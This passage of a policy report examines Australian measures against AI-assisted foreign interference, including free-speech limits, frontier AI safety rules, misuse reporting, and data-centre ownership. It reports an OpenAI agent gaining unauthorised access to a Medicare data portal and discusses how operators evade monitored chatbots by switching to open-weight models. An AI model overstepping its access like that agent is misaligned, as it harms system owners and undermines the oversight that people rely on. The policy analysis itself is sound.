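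The law will also let users opt out of feeds chosen by algorithms, which could help indirectly. Those who opt out would see fewer posts from accounts they do not follow, and most known operations have few followers. But people seldom change default settings, and those who do are probably not the easiest to fool.

The bill that the Senate committee examined also covered researchers' access to platform data and "sock puppet" identities, false accounts that investigators can use to see what a service shows different kinds of user. With better access, researchers could find out how many people saw a campaign's posts. The value of that access would depend on whether they could use it to study political content or only the harms covered by the duty.

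### The free speech objection

Critics of content rules worry that a law against foreign propaganda would have to give somebody the power to decide what is false, and that this power would mostly affect Australians. Political claims are often disputed, and officials can be wrong. During a campaign, a mistaken order to remove a true story may do harm before a court can overturn it.

Fines can lead platforms to remove legitimate posts even without an order. A platform that can be fined for leaving up harmful falsehoods, but not for removing legitimate posts, has a reason to remove anything doubtful. The misinformation bill's limits on forced removal would not have fully eliminated this incentive, since platforms could still have removed too much to satisfy the regulator.

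Australia has no general constitutional right to free speech, but the High Court has held since 1992 that the Constitution implies a freedom of political communication, because voters cannot properly choose members of parliament without information and debate. This freedom limits the laws parliaments can make and does not give individuals a right to publish.

A court considering a challenge first asks whether the law burdens political communication. If it does, the law must have a legitimate purpose compatible with representative government. It must also be proportionate, meaning that it serves that purpose, that no obvious and equally practical alternative would restrict speech less, and that its benefits justify the burden.

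South Australia's ban on misleading election advertisements passed a version of this test in 1995, when the state's Supreme Court upheld it, partly because false statements of fact do not help voters to choose. A broader law might not survive. The ban covers only statements of fact in election advertisements, whereas the misinformation bill would have covered much of what people post online all year, and no court ever considered the bill.

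The High Court has also upheld a law aimed at hidden foreign influence. In 2021 LibertyWorks, a libertarian think tank that had organised a conservative conference with an American group, challenged the duty to sign the foreign influence register. It lost five to two. The majority accepted that the register burdened political communication, but thought that telling the public about a foreign connection justified the burden.

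This suggests that Parliament would find it easier to defend rules about who is speaking than rules about what is true. Rules about identity would also work better against foreign interference, because they could cover accurate articles published under a false name. A platform can establish that 200 accounts share the same devices without deciding whether any of their opinions are correct. However, a ban on all false names would also expose whistleblowers and dissidents who are hiding from the governments that interfere in Australia, so the rule would have to target coordinated deception.

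A ban on deepfakes falls somewhere between the two. Whether a politician said the words in a video is usually a simpler question than whether her economic policy will work. But someone has to answer it quickly, and neither people nor detection software can reliably do so from the video alone.

There is also a practical objection to giving the job to the AEC, which has long resisted judging political truth because the losing side would accuse it of bias. Most Australians think officials count the votes fairly, and removing some false posts is not worth risking that trust. South Australia does give the task to its electoral commissioner, but a separate body could do it federally.

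### Rules that reach an operator abroad

An anonymous operator overseas can ignore most rules that apply to individuals. The table compares how the main rules would apply to a false claim that a candidate took a bribe.

| Rule | Who has to comply | Does it cover the false claim? | How it could affect an anonymous operator abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on misleading voters about casting a vote | Anyone who publishes during the election period | No | Only if investigators identify the operator |
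| Authorisation rule | Parties, candidates and paid advertisers | No, if the advertisement is properly authorised | A platform can reject a paid advertisement |
| South Australia's advertising ban | Advertisers in state elections | Yes, in an advertisement | Only if investigators identify the operator |
| Defamation law | Anyone who publishes | Yes, if the candidate sues | Only if the candidate can find the operator |
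| Voluntary code | Companies that sign it | Depends on the company's policies | Through the platform |
| Digital duty of care | Online services | Probably not | Through the platform, for the harms it covers |

An advantage of regulating platforms is that they can close an account without knowing who operates it. Large platforms also have staff, customers and revenue in Australia, so a fine is a credible threat. But the operator can open another account or move to a service that is less likely to comply with Australian law.

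Some operations make little use of social media platforms. Pravda Australia is a website, and the Iranian operators sent their articles to publications overseas. A duty on Facebook or X could limit the links people share there but would not remove the original articles. The duty also applies to AI chatbot providers, whose products have repeated claims from the Pravda network, but it is not clear that a false claim about Ukraine is among the harms they must prevent.

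Stopping the payments may be the simplest measure against fakes made for money. Facebook was paying some of the pages in the Sri Lankan network. Parliament could require platforms to verify who receives advertising income from pages about Australian politics, and to withhold it from pages that hide who runs them. The government would not have to judge individual posts. However, page owners could still earn money from advertisements on outside websites, and the measure would not deter foreign intelligence services, which do not need the income.

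## Would the government's promised measures reduce interference?

The measures Wong named would probably do more against hacking and AI accidents than against foreign influence operations. Rules for frontier AI companies could help if they required the companies to tell the government when a foreign state misuses their models. But the rules were a response to a break-in by an AI agent that no foreign state had sent. Stronger cyber defences and checks on who owns data centres mainly protect information and equipment. International agreements could make AI development safer without giving any government a reason to stop interfering in Australia.

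### How the frontier AI rules came about

In *AI in Australia's interests*, a speech at the University of Sydney on 15 July 2026, Prime Minister Albanese announced mandatory "Australian Standards for AI", with national legislation to reach Parliament early in 2027. He also created an Office of AI in his department to coordinate the work. Clayton Utz's *From Principles to Power Points*, a law firm's briefing for businesses, calls the speech the fullest statement of federal AI policy up to then.

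The standards Albanese described were mainly about copyright, where companies may build large data centres, and how much power and water those centres may use. He mentioned foreign interference only briefly, saying that extremists and state actors already use AI to make propaganda for young people and "to spread disinformation that targets democracies". He said the defence and home affairs ministers were working on this with their agencies and Australia's Five Eyes partners. He proposed no rules on the safety of AI models.

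Albanese did not yet know that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to a government data portal the month before. The portal, the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, is linked to Australia's universal health scheme. OpenAI told the government in September. Information Age later reported that Albanese thought the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

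The breach was not foreign interference, because no foreign state was behind it. But an American company held the evidence of what had happened to an Australian target, and Australian ministers waited about three months to hear of it. The same situation arises with influence operations.

A bipartisan parliamentary committee sent Albanese its early advice on 12 October. According to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), the committee wanted the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted security agencies to get early access to new models as a condition of letting companies train them in Australia. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had apologised to the committee earlier that month. He said staff could now stop a training run if a model used the internet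 in a way it was not supposed to, and that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents.

On 10 November Albanese announced rules that Wong promised again two weeks later. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reported that frontier AI companies operating in Australia will have to allow independent evaluation of their models, keep security controls in place from development to deployment, and quickly notify the government of incidents. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* adds that they will have to assess risks and keep disclosing their safety frameworks. The rules would cover companies that develop and operate frontier models, according to Telecompaper's *Australia plans AI safety regulator and mandatory incident reporting*.

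A new regulator will be able to impose significant penalties. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review into the Medicare breach, including one to consider criminal penalties for the worst failures to comply. It plans to legislate the safety rules and change criminal law in 2027. That should be in time for the next federal election, due in 2028, but probably too late for the New South Wales election in March 2027.

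### Would the rules have caught Alice Johnson?

The rapid review wanted the government to consider making companies report cyber incidents or misaligned behaviour, which means a model acting against the intentions of the people responsible for it. The Iranian operation behind the Alice Johnson articles used ChatGPT, and OpenAI eventually noticed. But the operation fit neither category, because ChatGPT did what its users asked and nobody had to break into a computer.

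The law's definition of an incident may therefore matter more for foreign interference than the size of the fines. If Parliament follows the review's wording, OpenAI can keep deciding whether and when to disclose an operation like this one. If the definition also covers serious misuse by people working for a foreign state, the company would have to report what it knew, such as the invented names, the websites and the country the users were in.

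These reports would be most useful while an operation was still running. Abigail Bradshaw, head of the Australian Signals Directorate, said in September that Australia has an early warning system for cyber threats but not yet a formal one for AI, according to Xinhua's *Australia missing early warning system for AI threats* (2026). She was talking mainly about attacks on computer systems. In those cases, agencies can circulate the internet addresses an attacker uses so that others can block them. A system for influence operations could circulate false bylines in the same way.

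That might have helped against the Iranian network. In March, the month of Alice Johnson's first article, Meta had already come across another of the network's invented names, "Michael Harrison". If Meta had passed the name to OpenAI and OpenAI had searched its records for it, an editor might have had a warning before accepting the second article. This assumes that OpenAI could have linked the two false names through its records, and that somebody would have told a small foreign affairs website.

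A duty to report misuse could also lead companies to report innocent customers. An exiled Iranian journalist in Melbourne might write in Persian, hide her location with a VPN, publish under a false name and ask a chatbot to polish her English. To the company running the chatbot, she would look a lot like the operators of the Iranian network. If the company faced penalties for missing a foreign operation but none for reporting an innocent customer, it would have good reason to report her. Parliament could limit this risk by requiring stronger evidence than language and location, and by restricting what agencies may do with the names they receive.

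Independent evaluation is harder to apply to propaganda than to hacking. An evaluator can count how often a model refuses to plan a covert campaign, but refusals don't always prevent one. The campaign against Sanae Takaichi went ahead after ChatGPT had refused to help plan it. The Iranian operators mostly wanted ordinary editing, and a model that refused to correct a freelancer's grammar would be useless to honest writers.

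Evaluators could do more by testing how well a company monitors its users. With the company's consent, they could run a mock influence operation from several accounts and measure how long staff took to notice. Banks and government departments already test their defences this way, by hiring people to attack their systems. Evaluators could also ask chatbots a fixed list of questions and check how often the answers cite sites in the Pravda network. That would measure a channel of Russian influence that closing accounts can't block, and evaluators would only have to recognise the sites, not judge every political claim.

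The government's existing AI Safety Institute could do some of this work. It is to monitor and test emerging AI capabilities and harms and advise regulators, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*. Because its role is advisory, it would need the new regulator's powers to test an unwilling company's systems.

The security controls could also make it harder for a foreign intelligence service to steal a frontier model and run it on its own computers, where no company could monitor its use. This matters more for hacking, where the strongest model may find flaws that others miss, than for propaganda, which weaker models already write well enough.

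### Operators the rules cannot reach

When an operator runs an open-weight model on a private computer, no provider can report the misuse or close the account. The regulator might penalise the company that released the model, if that company operates in Australia, but cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. It would have even less power over a foreign government that builds its own model. GoLaxy, the Beijing company that profiled American politicians, has no reason to report incidents to the Australian government.

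The rules could also push operators from one group into the other. An invented example shows how much difference that could make. Suppose 100 foreign operations aim at Australia and 60 of them use closely monitored models. The companies catch half of those 60 and close their accounts, but two-thirds of the operators they catch switch to an open-weight model and carry on:

*operations ended = 100 × 0.6 × 0.5 × ⅓ = 10*

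Closing accounts would end 10 operations. If the companies also had to report every operation they caught, the government would learn about 30, including the 20 that continued. An agency that knows an operation's websites and false names can keep following it after the operators change models. Reporting may therefore be more useful than enforcement against individual users.

The example leaves out what operators would do once they knew about the reporting rule. Careful ones would avoid monitored models from the start, so the companies would increasingly catch amateurs and rushed contractors. Musser's 2023 cost estimates suggest that switching to unmonitored models would not cost a large propaganda outfit much. Australian agencies would still gain something, since several publicly known operations came to light because their operators were careless about which chatbot they used.

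### What cyber defences protect

Wong's second promise was to strengthen Australia's "critical technology, infrastructure and cyber resilience". The Australian Signals Directorate reported in October that hackers and state-backed groups were using AI to find weaknesses faster and attack on a larger scale, according to The Straits Times. The defence minister, Richard Marles, urged people to update their computers and "harden their systems". The parliamentary committee wanted the government to start with its own data by immediately reviewing the protections on all its repositories.

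Some interference begins with a break-in. Hackers might leak a party's emails before a vote, take over a community leader's real account and post in her name, or search a hospital's or phone company's records for the address of a dissident whom a foreign government wants to frighten. AI is especially helpful for searching records because it can sort through a stolen database that analysts would not have time to read. In these cases, a software update or a second login check could prevent harm that a later fact-check or prosecution would not undo.

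However, public accounts describe few operations against Australia that depended on hacking. Cyber defences would not have stopped the Iranian articles, the Pravda websites, the pro-Russian influencers or the arson attacks. But a secret hack-and-leak attempt that failed would not appear in the public record.

### Who controls the data centres?

In November Mike Burgess of ASIO told the Brisbane Times and the television programme 60 Minutes that foreign states might secretly try to control Australian data centres. *Ketua perisik Australia beri amaran pusat data berisiko dedah maklumat sensitif*, a report on the Malaysian news site Awani, gives his hypothetical example. A foreign state covertly invests in a data centre project and gains control of the infrastructure, which gives it physical or remote access to the equipment or the information inside.

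That account reached Malaysia through Russian state media, which have their own reasons to publicise Western worries. But Information Age's *Australian data centre builds face Trump tax threat* (2026) reports that Marles, asked about the warning on ABC television, agreed that data centres create "a new vector, a new avenue for foreign actors". Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, had made much the same point about AI capability in Australia becoming a target.

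Burgess described data centres as equal parts hype, opportunity and threat. He had said the same about AI in general in an April 2024 speech (ASIO, 2024). He complained then of a "yawning chasm" between what AI could do and what its promoters claimed, but also gave ASIO's assessment that AI would allow "a step change in adversary capability".

Unlike a hacker, a hidden owner can employ the technicians who handle the servers and replace parts. Whoever runs the building's control system can also switch off the power or cooling. Encryption protects stored data if only the customer holds the keys, but most computers have to decrypt data before they can work on it, and encryption can't stop someone from cutting the power.

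Much of what a hostile owner could do would be espionage or sabotage rather than interference. It would become interference if, for example, the foreign government threatened to block access to a state's health records unless ministers dropped a policy, or used stolen files to find and intimidate its critics. An intruder with deep enough access might also alter an AI model so that it gave slanted political answers. In the American experiment by Velez and colleagues, a secretly biased chatbot barely moved opinions in eight weeks, which suggests that this would be a poor use of such rare access.

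Australian law already covers part of this risk. Under the Foreign Acquisitions and Takeovers Act, foreign investors need approval before they start a "national security business" or buy a direct interest in one, usually 10 per cent or more, whatever the price. These include businesses that own or operate critical infrastructure. Foreign government investors face similar rules for a much wider range of businesses. The treasurer can refuse an investment, attach conditions to it or, in some circumstances, order an investor to sell.

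The Security of Critical Infrastructure Act regulates how owners run critical infrastructure, including data centres that mainly serve governments or hold important data for other critical infrastructure, such as electricity networks. Those responsible for these data centres must tell the government who owns and controls them, and must manage risks from staff, suppliers and hackers. They have 12 hours to report a cyber incident that is seriously disrupting essential services, and 72 hours to report less serious ones.

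These laws work when an investor fills in the forms truthfully, which the investor in Burgess's example does not do. A foreign intelligence service could put its money through a fund in a third country and stay below the 10 per cent threshold, or supply a loan whose terms give it influence. The government can act when it discovers the deception, but it needs intelligence to discover it. The infrastructure law also might not cover a data centre built only to train an American company's models until the centre began serving a government or an electricity network.

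The July standards could have closed that gap, but the data centre rules Albanese listed were about location, energy and water. Parliament could add a duty to disclose the ultimate owners and lenders of every large AI data centre, whoever its customers are. The extra cost would be small for honest investors, who already give much of this information to their banks. A dishonest investor would have to lie to the government in writing, and investigators could then try to prove that the statement was false.

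Pressure to approve projects quickly discourages careful checks. Awani also cites Transparency International Australia, an anti-corruption group, which found that executives from ten leading data centre companies had 119 meetings with officials in four states and the Australian Capital Territory over three years. The companies used at least 64 lobbyists, including 29 former ministers. That is only about four meetings a year for each company, and lobbying is lawful. The number of former ministers is more striking, because state governments compete for these projects and have little to gain from questioning a lender.

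### Lessons from nuclear weapons and social media

Of Wong's two precedents, nuclear non-proliferation spread through treaties, while online safety rules spread as one parliament after another passed its own law.

Australia's best nuclear example is the treaty banning nuclear test explosions. When negotiations in Geneva stalled in 1996, Australia took the text to the United Nations General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority. That was skilful diplomacy by a country without nuclear weapons. Three decades later the treaty is still not in force, because every state on a specified list must ratify it first. The United States, China and Iran have never ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. China, Iran and Russia also appear in accounts of interference or hacking aimed at Australia.

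Nuclear rules also depend on material that inspectors can find and count. Uranium enrichment needs large plants, and the International Atomic Energy Agency can compare a country's declared stock with what its inspectors find. Training a frontier model is similar in that it takes huge numbers of specialised chips in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. But a team can run an influence operation with an open-weight model and a few rented servers, which leaves inspectors no comparable material to count.

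Online safety is the more promising precedent. Australia announced its ban on social media for under-16s in September 2024, and by July 2026 more than 20 countries had introduced or were introducing their own age limits, according to Albanese. This shows that a medium-sized country can act first and have others follow without a treaty, although some of those governments may have acted for domestic reasons, and the number of countries adopting limits is not evidence that the ban works.

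The same approach could spread a duty to report state-linked misuse. If Australia, Canada, Japan and the European Union all required it, a company could use one reporting system for all of them, and an operator exposed in one country would be known in the rest. This would work because the duty would fall on companies, which want customers in those countries, though it would not bind foreign intelligence services.

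### Working with China on AI safety

Australia is also seeking broader international cooperation on AI. At the United Nations in September, Albanese called for global cooperation and guardrails on AI, and Australia and China agreed to hold talks on AI after the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in November, according to 葉. Wong told the Senate that countries needed to build trust with each other and cooperate "when things go wrong", Xinhua reported.

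Britain has since offered a forum, the G20, where it will hold the presidency in 2027. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" that Britain will pursue in that role, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced. It would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. The provisions on disclosure and independent checks closely match what Australia plans to require at home, so Australia would have practical experience to offer. But the G20 includes China and Russia and works by consensus, so a strong clause on covert propaganda is very unlikely.

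China is an awkward partner in talks because both of Australia's foreign interference convictions and the campaign against Takaichi had links to Beijing. That doesn't make talks pointless. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on nuclear weapons while spying on each other, because neither wanted an accidental war.

The comparison suggests that the talks could cover AI accidents and fraud more easily than interference. An AI agent that breaks into a health system by mistake could as easily break into one in Shanghai, and both governments would want to hear about it quickly. Both also suffer from AI-assisted fraud. But interference benefits one government at the other's expense. A promise to stop would be hard to verify, and China denies ever having interfered in Australia.

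Talks could also do some harm. To show good faith, Australian officials might describe how they evaluate models or detect misuse, which would help people running interference operations avoid detection. Ministers can reduce that risk by limiting what officials share. Ministers might also delay naming China as responsible for an operation to avoid spoiling a meeting. This is harder to prevent because the public rarely learns when a government has decided not to name the country responsible. If officials rather than ministers made these announcements on a regular schedule, as in Canada's weekly election briefings, a diplomatic delay would be easier to notice.

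The United States poses a different difficulty because its companies run the chatbots Australia depends on for evidence, and their interests are not always Australia's. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and for outside evaluators to check safety measures, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed. But Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister responsible for the digital economy, said he did not favour leaving the rules to the companies or "to the superpowers", Xinhua reported. That is a reasonable position for a government, but Australia will need both the companies and Washington to cooperate to get reports of misuse in time.

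### Faster adoption, or more skills?

The government wants AI companies to build in Australia as well as follow safety rules. The Coalition has helped make the case for building here. Liberal senator Jonno Duniam co-chaired the joint parliamentary committee, whose final report supports more data centres and the ability to train frontier models in Australia. The committee would reserve some computing capacity for domestic use and set conditions for companies that train advanced models here, according to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*.

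Security is one argument for moving quickly. Bradshaw told organisations to embrace AI as a defensive tool because attackers are already using it against outdated systems. A slow adopter would face faster attacks with the same number of analysts. More local AI could also give Australia influence over AI companies. If they train models in Australia, the government can demand early access to them for its security agencies in return.

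Albanese shares part of this view. He said in July that Australia could lose the investment if it tried to legislate for every possible risk, and that the need for land and energy lets the country "set the terms". The Coalition also puts conditions on its support for AI development. Duniam wants Australian writers and artists to control how AI companies use their work and to be paid for it, which would make training AI in Australia more expensive.

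The bargaining position soon looked weaker. On 20 November Donald Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad, without explaining how it would work. Marles replied that Australia would still like the investment. He said the companies have good reason to keep some of their infrastructure outside the United States, because having it all in one country is a vulnerability. Local opposition may be as much of an obstacle. A proposed data centre in regional Queensland, with Anthropic as its main tenant, drew 595 submissions that opposed it or asked for a delay, and two that clearly supported it.

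Prins Ralston of the Australian Computer Society applied Marles's argument to Australia. If it is risky for the United States to keep everything in one country, he said, it is also risky for Australia to rely on a handful of overseas providers. He added that Australia was being offered as America's backup, but nobody had said what Australia's own backup was. He concluded that Australia has "a lease" rather than sovereignty.

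Ralston supported his complaint about skills by citing the hardware chain Bunnings, which was cutting 40 per cent of its technology team and moving the work offshore, and Qantas, which was cutting 850 corporate jobs. In July, however, Albanese had cited new official research showing that software and technology jobs were growing. Both can be true, since two large companies can cut staff while the whole industry expands. The society represents technology workers and has an interest in keeping their jobs in Australia.

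His objection matters most for the new regulator. Independent evaluators must understand frontier models well enough to find what a company has missed, and people with that knowledge can earn far more at the companies they would be checking. If the regulator cannot hire them, it may have to rely on the companies' own test results. The same shortage would affect ASIO and the police, who would have to interpret the companies' misuse reports. A small, well-paid team of evaluators would help more against interference than a general expansion of the technology workforce, and the government could start recruiting before the law passes.

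The table compares the measures with the main threats, based on what the government has said about its plans. The last row covers the problem that led to the frontier AI rules, although that problem is not interference.

| Threat | Frontier AI rules | Cyber and data centre security | International agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| False journalists created with a commercial chatbot | Useful if companies must report misuse | Little effect | Useful if other countries require the same reports |
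| Propaganda made with an open-weight or state-run model | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect |
| Websites whose claims chatbots repeat | Useful if evaluators test for it | Little effect | Some help if countries share lists of sites |
| Stolen emails leaked before a vote | Some help in keeping powerful models from thieves | Strong | Little effect |
| A foreign state's hidden stake in a data centre | Little effect | Strong if checks find the real owner | Some help in tracing money |
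| Paid influencers and hired arsonists | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect |
| An AI agent that breaks into a government system by accident | Strong | Strong | Useful for quick warnings |
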